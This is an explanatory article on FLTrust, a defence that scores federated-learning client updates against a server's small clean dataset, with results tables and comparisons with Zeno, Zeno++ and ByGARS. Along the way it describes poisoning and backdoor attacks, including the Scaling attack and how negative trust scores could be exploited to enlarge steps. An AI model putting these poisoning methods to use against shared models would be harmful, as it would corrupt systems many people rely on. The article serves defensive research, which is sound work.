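# FLTrust: scoring federated learning updates against a server's own clean data

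## Federated learning and the attacks a server must withstand

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without any of them handing the data over. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model, which the server combines into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind the messages people type and the photos they take on their phones. Google has since used it for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, and a group of more than ten pharmaceutical companies for drug discovery.

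Because clients keep their training data private, the server cannot check that a client trained on real data, or that it trained at all. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) proposed FLTrust, a rule for combining the clients' updates that is meant to keep the global model accurate even when many of the clients are hostile. They presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2021.

### One round of training

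Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has three steps.

1. The server sends the current global model to all the clients or to a random selection of them. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w$.
2. Each client starts from $w$ and trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the error on that batch fastest, and makes that change, once or many times over. The result is a local model $w_i$. The client sends back the difference $g_i = w_i - w$, which is its update.
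3. The server turns all the updates into a single change $g$ by some formula, the aggregation rule, and sets the new global model to $w + \alpha g$. The number $\alpha$, the learning rate, controls the size of the step.

Then the next round begins. Cao and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 2,500 rounds in their experiments, and every client took one training step in each round.

An update is a vector with one entry per parameter, so it has a direction and a length. In a model with two parameters, the update (3, 4) has length 5, since $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The update (30, 40) points the same way and is ten times as long, while (−3, −4) has the same length as (3, 4) and points the opposite way. The direction determines which parameters rise, which fall and in what proportion, and the length determines how far they move. The same geometry applies to real models, which have many more parameters.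 One of the fairly small networks that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370. An attacker can falsify an update's direction, its length or both.

The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. It averages the updates and weights each client by its number of training examples:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, $|D_i|$ is the number of examples client $i$ holds, and $N$ is the total over all clients. A client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), deployed systems at the time used only averaging.

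FedAvg doesn't limit the length of an update, so one client can outweigh the rest. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and nine of them propose raising a parameter by 1 while the tenth sends −100. The average is (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1, so the parameter falls even though nine of the ten clients proposed raising it.

The attacker can also choose the exact average. If the tenth client wants an average of −1, it sends −19, because (9 − 19)/10 = −1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if a server adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single client that knows the other updates can force any result. The proof applies the same arithmetic to vectors. Changing the weights does not help unless the server sets the attacker's weight to zero, which requires knowing who the attacker is.

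### What the attacker can do

Researchers call such malicious clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may fail in any way, including by deliberate sabotage. These clients may be genuine devices that an attacker has taken over or fake ones that the attacker has enrolled.

Cao and colleagues assume a strong attacker. Malicious clients may send arbitrary updates in every round and may coordinate with one another. At a minimum, the attacker knows the data and updates on the clients it controls, the learning rate, and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). In the setting that is hardest to defend against, full knowledge, it also knows every honest client's data and updates and the aggregation rule.

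Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that full knowledge is unrealistic when the data sit on many separate devices, and they use the setting to estimate the worst an attacker could do. This is sensible for testing a defence, because a rule that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less.

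The server is honest, and the attacker cannot compromise it, but the server does not know how many clients are malicious. Most earlier work assumed that fewer than half were. Fang and colleagues made this assumption, reasoning that an attacker with more than half the clients could easily manipulate the global model. FLTrust is meant to work without it.

FLTrust also assumes that the server can read each client's update individually. Some federated systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined total, because individual updates can leak private data. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) showed that a server could recover the complete set of labels in a client's private batch from one single-step update. However, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that a server that sees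 only the total cannot detect an abnormal update or trace it to its sender. Because FLTrust scores updates one by one, using it in its basic form means giving up the privacy that secure aggregation provides.

### Four attacks

Attacks on training are called poisoning. In *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training process or the update. Attacks also differ in purpose. An untargeted attack tries to raise the global model's error across ordinary inputs until the model is useless. A backdoor attack plants a hidden response to a particular trigger while leaving ordinary behaviour unchanged. Four attacks recur in the experiments on FLTrust.

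**Label flipping** is a form of data poisoning in which malicious clients keep their examples but change the labels, so that a handwritten 3, for instance, is marked as a 6. They then train as the protocol prescribes. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the aim is to raise the overall error. Other studies use the same name for relabelling one chosen class as another, so their figures are not directly comparable. Label flipping is crude, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that it may take a large share of poisoned examples to degrade a whole model. It can still be hard to detect. *FoggyTrust (2026)*, which applies FLTrust within small groups of clients, did poorly against it on two image datasets. The paper's explanation is that updates trained on wrong labels remain mathematically plausible and consistent with one another.

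The **Krum attack** is an untargeted model poisoning attack that Fang and colleagues designed against Krum, an aggregation rule that selects the single update closest to its nearest neighbours. The attacker tries to make Krum select a malicious update that moves the global model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken. These small setbacks accumulate over many rounds.

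The **Trim attack** comes from the same work and has the same purpose. It targets the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging the rest, and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter. Both attacks are versions of a general method that an attacker can use against any aggregation rule, including FLTrust.

The **Scaling attack**, introduced by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, is a backdoor attack. The attacker wants the model to classify ordinary inputs correctly but assign the attacker's chosen label to any input with a certain feature. In one of their examples, an image classifier labels cars with a racing stripe as birds. The attack is named for how the attacker scales up its update so that averaging it with honest updates does not remove the backdoor.

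The usual measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's target inputs that receive the attacker's label. Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to detect a backdoor. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained a sketch classifier using FedAvg with ten clients, some of which trained on images containing a trigger but did not scale up their updates. The attack success rate was 21.9% with 30% of clients malicious and 31.3% with 50%. Final accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, even when every client was malicious.

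### How many malicious clients to expect

Cao and colleagues make 20% of the clients malicious by default, and far more in some experiments. Real systems may not face attacks on this scale. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million Android devices to reach 25%. At the rates they consider practical, plain averaging still worked. On a dataset of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. With simple defences, most settings lost less than one percentage point even when 1% of clients were compromised.

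This does not contradict Blanchard and colleagues' proof, which concerns what an attacker could do if it knew every other update and could send one of any length. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured what particular attacks achieved, and in their results plain averaging seems less robust than the summary suggests. On the same handwriting data, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy under plain averaging by ten points, to 73.4%.

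They also studied only untargeted attacks, and a backdoor can work with very few compromised clients. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor worked half the time with 8 compromised participants, while ordinary data poisoning needed 400 to do the same.

Large malicious fractions are most plausible where enrolling fake clients is easy or the federation is small. But small federations often consist of banks or hospitals that are under contract and run professionally maintained software, which Shejwalkar and colleagues take as a reason to worry less. A test with 20 or 60 malicious clients out of 100 is probably best read as a stress test rather than a forecast.

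### Clients whose data differ

Updates from honest clients also differ, because the clients' data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, as if all the examples had been shuffled and dealt out at random. Each client's error is then an unbiased estimate of the error over everyone's data, and honest updates tend to agree apart from chance variation. Data are non-IID when the distributions differ between clients, which is normal in federated learning because the data on a phone reflect its owner's habits.

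Cao and colleagues use a parameter $q$ to control how much the clients' data differ, following a scheme from Fang and colleagues. For a task with $M$ classes, they split the clients at random into $M$ groups, one for each class. An example goes to the group for its class with probability $q$, and to each other group with probability $(1-q)/(M-1)$. Every client in the chosen group is equally likely to receive it.

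The paper's worked example uses MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with 100 clients and $q = 0.5$. The clients are split into ten groups of ten, one group for each digit. An image of a 5 goes to group 5 with probability 0.5 and to each other group with probability 0.5/9, or about 0.056. Since MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit, every client gets about 600 images. About 300 of these are fives if the client is in group 5, compared with about 33 in any other group.

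At $q = 0.1$, each image is equally likely to go to any group, so the data are IID. At $q = 1$, each client would hold images of only one digit. Cao and colleagues test on MNIST with $q$ set to 0.1 and 0.5, and use 0.5 for their three other image datasets.

The scheme skews only the mix of labels each client holds. All the fives come from one pool, so clients don't differ in handwriting style as real users would. The exception among the six datasets is a collection of smartphone sensor readings from 30 people, where each person is one client and the data differs naturally between them.

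Malicious updates are much harder to detect when honest clients' data differ, because a client with unusual data sends an unusual update, which can look just like an attack. Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median all compare updates with one another, on the assumption that malicious updates fall outside the cluster of honest ones. Non-IID data spreads out the honest cluster, which leaves room for an attacker to place harmful updates inside it. If colluding clients are in the majority, their updates may well form the tightest cluster and make the honest updates the outliers.

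Cao and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a "root of trust". Any client might be malicious, so the server has no independent reference for judging which updates are right. They propose that the server collect a small clean dataset of its own, called the root dataset, and train on it alongside the clients.

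## The root dataset and the server's own update

The server's operator gathers the root dataset for the task the clients are learning. The dataset has to be clean, meaning that no attacker has tampered with the examples or their labels. Cao and colleagues use 100 examples by default, few enough to label by hand. For digit recognition, the operator can pay people to label some images. According to the paper, Google has its employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction.

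A client usually holds at least as much data as the server. Each MNIST client has about 600 images, six times as many as the server. On CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, the 40 clients have an average of 100 examples each, the same number as the server.

By default, Cao and colleagues draw the root dataset at random from the full training data and then remove those examples from the clients' share. The server's examples therefore come from the same source as the clients' data, with roughly the same mix of classes. In a real deployment, an operator can try to collect data that matches the clients' data but can't guarantee that it will.

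### Computing the root update

In every round the server trains on the root dataset exactly as a client trains on its own data.

1. It starts from the current global model $w$, the same one it has just sent to the clients.
2. It draws a random batch $D_b$ of $b$ examples from the root dataset $D_0$.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss on that batch. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. The server moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, with a local learning rate $\beta$:

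$$w^{r} = w^{r-1} - \beta\, \nabla \text{Loss}(D_b;\, w^{r-1})$$

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken $R_l$ local steps, the same number as a client takes, and then subtracts the starting point. The result is the root update:

$$g_0 = w^{R_l} - w$$

The paper's pseudocode takes the gradient at the starting model $w$ in every step, which makes no difference in the experiments because $R_l = 1$. The experiments use a batch size of 32, or 64 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A root update on MNIST is therefore a rough estimate of the right direction, since it uses 32 images, about a third of the small root dataset, and the next round uses a different 32.

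The server copies the clients' settings so that its update is comparable with theirs. The length of a one-step update is the learning rate $\beta$ times the length of the gradient, so doubling the server's learning rate would double the length of its update. This matters because FLTrust rescales every client's update to the length of the server's update. The number of steps affects the update's direction as well as its length, since each step after the first starts from parameters that have already changed.

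The server needs a new root update every round because the direction that reduces the loss changes as the model changes. It starts each update from the current global model, rather than continuing to train its own, so that its update and the clients' updates have the same starting point. The server's extra work per round is about one client's training plus the scoring and rescaling, while the clients do the same work as under FedAvg.

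### Why the server leaves its own update out of the average

FLTrust uses the root update only to score and rescale the clients' updates. Each client receives a trust score from 0 to 1, which is higher the more closely its update's direction matches the root update's. The server also rescales every client's update to the root update's length. It then averages the clients' updates and leaves out the root update, even though that is the only update it knows to be honest.

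Cao and colleagues tested two alternatives to FLTrust on MNIST with $q = 0.5$ and, where there was an attack, 20% of clients malicious. In one of them, FLTrust-Server, the server ignores the clients and trains only on its own 100 examples, which gave a test error of 0.21. FLTrust had an error of 0.05 without an attack and at most 0.06 under any of the attacks, so the clients' data greatly improved the model even when 20% of clients were malicious. If an attack pushes FLTrust's error on this task above 0.21, the operator would have done better to train on the server's data alone.

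In FLTrust-withServer, the server averages the root update in with the clients' updates and gives it a trust score of 1.

| Error on MNIST, $q = 0.5$ | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| FLTrust-withServer | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a score of 1 gives the root update more influence than an honest client gets, even though the root dataset is small and may not match the clients' data. Honest clients score below 1, although the root update uses no more data than theirs, because they train on different examples from the server and their updates point in somewhat different directions.

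This explains an error of 0.07 instead of 0.05 well enough, but it is harder to see how it explains 0.94 under the adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of FLTrust. That error is worse than random guessing, which gives 0.90 with ten classes. Adding an honest update to an average should dilute the malicious ones, and a model trained on the root updates alone reaches 0.21. The paper does not discuss the 0.94 further, and it could reflect a training run that became unstable. The smaller gaps in the other columns are probably better evidence for leaving the root update out, since they all favour FLTrust.

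### How many examples the server needs

Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST with $q = 0.5$. With 100 examples, the error under attack was similar to that of FedAvg without an attack, and the success rate of the Scaling attack was close to zero. Larger root datasets improved these results only slightly.

MNIST is an easy task, and a balanced set of 100 images contains ten of each digit. The paper also uses 100 examples by default for its other datasets, none of which has more than ten classes. For a task with a thousand classes, 100 examples would leave out at least 900 of them, so 100 is not a good general rule.

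### When the root dataset over-represents one class

A root dataset can be unrepresentative even if nobody has tampered with it. Cao and colleagues measured this with a bias probability, the fraction of root examples that come from one chosen class, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. With ten classes, a bias probability of 0.1 means no bias. If the chosen class is the digit 1, a root dataset of 100 digits contains 40 ones and about seven of each other digit at 0.4, and only ones at 1.0.

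A biased root dataset distorts the trust scores. If the server trains mostly on images of the digit one, its update will mostly improve the model's recognition of ones, or just make the model answer "one" more often. Updates from honest clients with balanced data then align less with the root update, so their trust scores fall. Malicious clients can then earn similar trust scores with updates that align less with the root update.

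These are the errors that Cao and colleagues report on MNIST with $q = 0.1$ (IID data), with 20% of clients malicious in the columns for attacks:

| Share of ones in the root dataset | Without attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no bias) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
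| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 (only ones) | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The Krum attack does little harm at a bias probability of 0.4 but makes the model useless at 0.6. About 11% of MNIST's test images are ones, so a model that always predicts "one" has an error rate of 0.89. The models trained at 0.6 may have learned to do this.

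Without an attack, the table shows an error of 0.05 at 0.6 and 0.8, almost as low as with a balanced root dataset. An operator that checked the model's accuracy before anyone attacked would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the defence would fail under attack.

FLTrust also tolerated a bias probability of 0.4 on the other datasets. The error under each attack stayed within 0.04 of its value with an unbiased root dataset, except under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.27. At 0.6, the results varied widely across datasets. No attack raised the error above 0.09 on the smartphone sensor data, but the adaptive attack raised it to 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 0.89 on the tissue images. At 1.0, the method failed on most datasets even without an attack. The error was 0.34 on the IID version of MNIST, 0.48 on the sensor data, and between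 0.80 and 0.90 on the other four datasets.

Non-IID data usually makes defence harder, but at a bias probability of 0.6 the Krum attack produced an error of only 0.12 on MNIST with $q = 0.5$, compared with 0.89 with IID data. Cao and colleagues don't comment on this. One possible reason is that with $q = 0.5$, images of the digit 1 make up about half the data held by ten clients, so the honest clients among them still send updates that agree with the skewed root update and keep high trust scores.

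More recently, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) varied the bias on Purchase, a dataset of customer transactions with 100 classes. Their paper, *XFED*, also reports how far an attack they designed lowered accuracy when 20% of clients were malicious.

| Bias probability | Accuracy without attack | Loss of accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91% | 8.83 points |
| 0.3 | 71.52% | 9.95 points |
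| 0.5 | 68.50% | 10.25 points |
| 0.7 | 61.90% | 14.82 points |
| 0.9 | 60.22% | 17.11 points |

Accuracy under attack therefore fell from about 65% at the lowest bias to about 43% at the highest. The decline is more gradual than the collapse on MNIST, and it appears before any attack, so an operator would have some warning. However, the bias values for the two datasets are not on the same scale. Purchase has 100 classes, so an even share for one class is 0.01. By Mouri and colleagues' definition, the lowest setting in their table already gives one class ten times that share. In a root dataset of 100 examples, the size they describe using, that leaves 90 examples for the other 99 classes, so at least nine classes have none. It is not clear from this test how FLTrust performs on Purchase with a balanced root dataset.

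Cao and colleagues conclude that FLTrust works as long as the root dataset does not differ too much from the clients' data. Their results support this for differences in the mix of classes, the kind they tested. These are also the easiest to correct, because an operator who knows roughly what mix the clients have can count the labels in the root dataset and collect more of whatever is missing. Counting labels would not reveal other differences. For example, Google's employees may type about different things from the public, and images that one hospital labels may come from a different scanner from those used elsewhere. Neither paper's bias test measures the effect of a root dataset with the right classes in the right proportions but the wrong kind of examples.

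### When an attacker reaches the root dataset

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, which could happen if the operator takes the examples from the internet or an insider tampers with them. They report no experiment on this, but the bias results suggest the damage could be severe. Even with no attacker present, a root dataset of genuine, correctly labelled examples of a single class was enough to ruin most of the models. Wrong labels could do more damage, because the root update would then point away from the honest updates. Honest clients would lose their trust scores, and any client whose update fit the wrong labels would gain trust.

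To keep the root dataset clean, the FLTrust paper proposes that the operator have its own employees produce and label the examples. That seems reasonable for 100 examples, and guarding them is far easier than vetting every client. However, an insider could still corrupt most of the set by altering only a few dozen labels. As future work, the paper suggests dividing the root dataset into parts that the operator trusts to different degrees. Some later variants spread root data over several nodes.

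### Earlier methods with clean data at the server

Before FLTrust, several research groups had already given the server clean data for judging what it receives. Most of them wrote about distributed training in general, in which machines called workers send gradients to a server. Cao and colleagues describe FLTrust as the first federated learning method to "bootstrap" trust, meaning that the server supplies its own starting point for deciding which clients to trust. The earlier methods are directly comparable with FLTrust when clients take a single training step, as in the FLTrust experiments, because an update is then the gradient reversed and multiplied by the learning rate.

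Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2019, have the server try out each gradient on a few examples of its own. A gradient $u$ gets the score

$$f_r(w) - f_r(w - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on the server's examples, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is a small constant. The first two terms measure how much the loss falls if the server applies the gradient, and the last is a penalty for length. The server discards the $b$ gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws its examples after the gradients arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their gradients to them. In the experiments it used only four examples each time.

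Zeno needs only one honest worker, but the operator must set $b$ at least as high as the number of faulty ones, an estimate that FLTrust doesn't need. Zeno's convergence proof also assumes that the server's examples are an unbiased sample of the whole task. Where workers hold different kinds of data, Xie and colleagues have in mind a server that owns the entire training set and hands out parts of it, which is not how federated learning works.

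A method closer to FLTrust computes a gradient from the clean data and compares the workers' gradients with it. Cao and Lai (2019) published one in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, having presented part of the work in 2018. (This is Xinyang Cao; the first author of FLTrust is Xiaoyu Cao.) Their server computes a gradient $g_0$ on a small clean dataset in every round and accepts a worker's gradient $g_j$ only if

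$$\lVert g_j - g_0 \rVert \le \xi \lVert g_0 \rVert$$

where $\xi$ is a constant that the operator chooses. In one experiment it was about 0.27. If $g_0$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, the server then accepts any gradient within about 1.3 of it. It accepts (3, 5), which is 1 away. It rejects (6, 8), which is 5 away, although this gradient points in exactly the right direction. FLTrust would halve its length and give it full trust.

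After this test, the server includes its own gradient when it averages the accepted ones, which FLTrust does not do. In Cao and Lai's simulated regression problem, their method still converged with 90 of 100 workers malicious, and it did better than the server training alone on its 1,000 clean examples. It also worked on two-class image tasks with 30 of 50 workers malicious. The attacks were simple: malicious workers sent reversed or random gradients. The proof covers any number of attackers, but without a limit on that number it guarantees no better accuracy than the server could reach with its clean data alone, because in the worst case every worker is malicious.

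The use of clean server data in federated learning also predates FLTrust. In the 2020 USENIX Security paper that introduced the Krum and Trim attacks, Fang and colleagues proposed that the server use a validation dataset to remove suspicious updates in each round. Three of the four people who wrote FLTrust also worked on that paper. The FLTrust paper notes that the earlier method was ineffective in many cases and that it used the validation dataset to discard updates, while FLTrust uses the root dataset to weight and rescale them.

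Even the rescaling has a close precedent. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, adapted their earlier method to training in which the server handles each gradient as it arrives and has no others to compare it with. The server computes a gradient $v$ on validation data, rescales the worker's gradient so that the result $g$ has the same length as $v$, and accepts it if

$$\gamma \langle v, g \rangle - \rho \lVert g \rVert^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$$

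Here $\epsilon$ is a constant that sets how lenient the test is, and $\langle v, g \rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For two vectors of equal length, this is $\lVert v \rVert^2$ times the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. Dividing through by $\gamma \lVert v \rVert^2$ gives

$$\cos\theta \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

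The test therefore amounts to requiring a minimum cosine, the same measure of direction FLTrust uses for its trust scores. The main difference is that Zeno++ accepts or rejects a gradient outright, whereas FLTrust gives it more or less weight. The first version of *Zeno++* appeared in March 2019, well before FLTrust, although the rescaling may date from a later revision.

*ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020), first posted six months before FLTrust, also used agreement with the server's gradient to weight workers' gradients. It gives each worker a reputation score, which serves as the weight. In the faster of its two algorithms, the server updates the score in each round with the inner product of the worker's gradient and the server's gradient. If a worker always sends its gradient reversed, its score becomes negative and the weighting turns the gradient the right way round, so the server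 can learn even from an attacker. This relies on attackers behaving consistently, and the proof assumes that each one's pattern of behaviour stays fixed throughout training. FLTrust scores every update afresh and gives no weight to those that point the wrong way.

Read broadly, the claim to be first does not hold. Using clean server data as the reference for judging updates was an established idea by 2020, and so was aiming to survive a malicious majority. Cao and colleagues cite *Zeno* in a list of robust aggregation rules but do not mention Cao and Lai, *Zeno++* or *ByGARS*. The claim is doubtful even for federated learning alone, because of Fang and colleagues' filter and because Regatti and colleagues explicitly include the federated case. *FLTrust* does appear to be new in combining a weight that depends only on the direction of the current update with a common length taken from the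 root update, without a cut-off to tune or an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

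## The trust score: cosine similarity with negative values removed

Once the server has its root update $g_0$, it scores each client by direction. The trust score of client $i$ is the cosine of the angle between its update $g_i$ and the root update, or zero if that cosine is negative:

$$TS_i = \max(0,\, c_i), \qquad c_i = \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert g_0 \rVert}$$

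The cosine $c_i$ is also called the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Its numerator, the inner product, is large when both vectors have large entries of the same sign in the same places, but it also grows with the vectors' lengths. Dividing by both lengths removes that effect and leaves a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the angle between the vectors. In neural networks, the operation $\max(0, x)$ is called ReLU, so Cao and colleagues call the score a ReLU-clipped cosine similarity.

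Suppose the root update is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Client's update | Angle to root update | Inner product | Client's length | Cosine | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 0° | 50 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| (4.96, −0.60) | 60° | 12.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (4, −3) | 90° | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 180° | −25 | 5 | −1 | 0 |

When the server takes one training step, as in the original experiments, a positive cosine means that a small enough move along the client's update would reduce the loss on the server's own batch, and a negative cosine means that it would increase that loss.

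### Why the server removes negative cosines

The server multiplies each rescaled update by its score, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the scores. If it kept negative scores, an update pointing away from the root update would still enter the total, with its direction reversed.

A negative trust score would reverse an update, which can help if the update is the exact opposite of the root update. For example, if the root update is (3, 4), reversing (−3, −4) recovers it. *ByGARS* uses negative weights in this way to learn from attackers. But few updates with a negative cosine are exact opposites of the root update. An update at 120° to the root update has a cosine of −0.5, and most of its length is at right angles to the root update. An attacker can choose that part freely, and if it knows that the server will reverse the update, it can reverse that part in advance.

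Dividing by the sum of the scores causes more trouble, because negative scores shrink that sum. Suppose ten honest clients each have a cosine of 0.4, about what Perifanis and Pavlidis measured. Each rescaled update then moves the model 0.4 root lengths in the root direction, and so does their weighted average. If two of the ten instead send exact opposites of the root update, the sum of the scores falls from 4 to 8 × 0.4 − 2 = 1.2. The total movement in the root direction before dividing is 8 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 2 = 3.28, because the negative scores reverse the two opposite updates and each contributes a full root length. The average is 3.28/1.2, or about 2.7 root lengths, nearly seven times the original step. With three such clients, the sum of the scores is −0.2, and the model moves about 20 root lengths backwards.

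Cao and colleagues tested a variant without clipping, FLTrust-NoReLU, on MNIST with $q = 0.5$. Its error was 0.90 under label flipping and the Krum, Trim and adaptive attacks, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 for FLTrust. The variant's error was 0.94 under the Scaling attack. Even with no attack, its error was 0.28, worse than the 0.21 the server reached by training on its own 100 examples.

Clipping also changed the result without an attack, so some honest clients' updates must have had negative cosines with the server's. Similarly, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that when honest clients took a single training step, many pairs of their updates had negative cosines, even with IID data. Clipping therefore discards some honest updates. The loss is usually temporary, because the server and the clients draw new batches in the next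 round.

### How scores become weights

FLTrust gives some weight to every update within 90° of the root update, so it doesn't necessarily filter out malicious clients, though it is often described that way. An update from a backdoor attacker that trains mostly on correct examples will usually fall within that range. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments, FLTrust reduced the attackers' influence but never excluded any of them. All ten clients had a positive score in every round of every run, including the runs in which half or all of them were malicious.

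This makes the score a mediocre tool for identifying attackers. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) used FLTrust as a detector and reported accuracies between 0.70 and 0.91 across several attacks and settings. If 20% of clients are malicious, a detector that calls every client honest has an accuracy of 0.80. FLTrust can still aggregate updates well despite poor detection, because it only needs to give harmful updates little weight.

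The server divides each score by the sum of all the scores, so a client's weight in the average depends on how its score compares with the other clients' scores. Three clients with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 get weights of 44%, 44% and 11%. Clients with scores of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01 get the same weights, even though their updates are much less aligned with the root update. The two higher-scoring updates are about 66° from the root update in the first case and nearly 88° in the second, where the third update is more than 89° away.

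Because FLTrust divides by the sum of the trust scores, honest clients can score well below 1 without losing their combined influence. However, it also cannot give a whole round less weight when all its scores are low. If one client scores 0.001 and the rest score zero, that client determines the entire update.

It also affects the variant in which the server includes its own update in the average with a score of 1. The server's update counts as much as 2.5 client updates when clients score 0.4, and as much as 25 when they score 0.04.

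### Honest clients whose classes the server lacks

A client can get a score of zero because it holds the data that the server is missing. The biases in a classifier's output layer, one for each class, show how this happens. Raising a class's bias makes the model more likely to predict that class. According to the gradient formula given by Perifanis and Pavlidis, a training step raises a class's bias if the class is more common in the batch than the model predicts on average, and lowers it if the class is less common.

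If an untrained model gives each of three classes, A, B and C, a probability of 1/3, and the root dataset contains equal numbers of A and B but no C, the root update changes the three biases in proportion to (1/6, 1/6, −1/3). An honest client with only C sends changes in proportion to (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). These vectors point in opposite directions, so the client's cosine similarity on the biases alone is −1. The disagreement is probably milder over the whole model, because different classes can benefit from some of the same changes in earlier layers.

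The same effect may explain a result from the tests in which the root dataset contained only ones. Without any attack, the error on MNIST was 0.34 with IID data but 0.80 with $q = 0.5$. About 10% of an IID client's data are ones, and an untrained model gives that class a probability of about 10%, so the client's update hardly changes the bias for that class. With $q = 0.5$, ones make up only about 6% of most clients' data, so their updates lower the bias while the root update raises it.

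*FoggyTrust* gives the example of a keyboard used across the United States. People in Wisconsin may write differently from people in Alabama, so a single root dataset may not represent all users. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure-CHG* that using cosine similarity to measure how much clients contribute rewards conformity and penalises clients with rare but valuable data.

Judging clients against one another rather than against a fixed standard helps only partly. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) tried this in a different system, and its method still accepted fewer honest clients when the mix of labels became severely skewed. The paper notes that its acceptance rates do not show whether the rejected clients were mainly those with unusual or small datasets. Average accuracy has the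 same limitation for FLTrust, because a model can do well overall while performing poorly for the few clients who hold a rare class.

### Random updates and weak agreement

Half of all directions lie within 90° of the root update, regardless of the number of parameters. In two dimensions, many of these directions are close to the root update, but in a model with many parameters, almost all of them are nearly at right angles to it. The cosine between a fixed vector and a random vector with $d$ entries has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.0008 for the network with 1,663,370 parameters that McMahan and colleagues trained.

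FLTrust therefore handles random noise well. About half the clients that send noise get a positive score, but the average across all of them, including those that score zero, is only about 0.0003. Roughly 1,300 such clients together would match the weight of one honest client with a score of 0.4.

Honest updates contain noise too. Suppose each one is the sum of a part that it shares with the root update, of length $s$, and an independent random part, of length $n$, and that the root update has the same make-up. In high dimension the random parts are almost at right angles to everything else, so only the shared parts contribute to the inner product:

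$$c \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n^2}$$

The cosine is 0.5 if the noise is as long as the shared part, 0.1 if the noise is three times as long, and about 0.01 if it is ten times as long.

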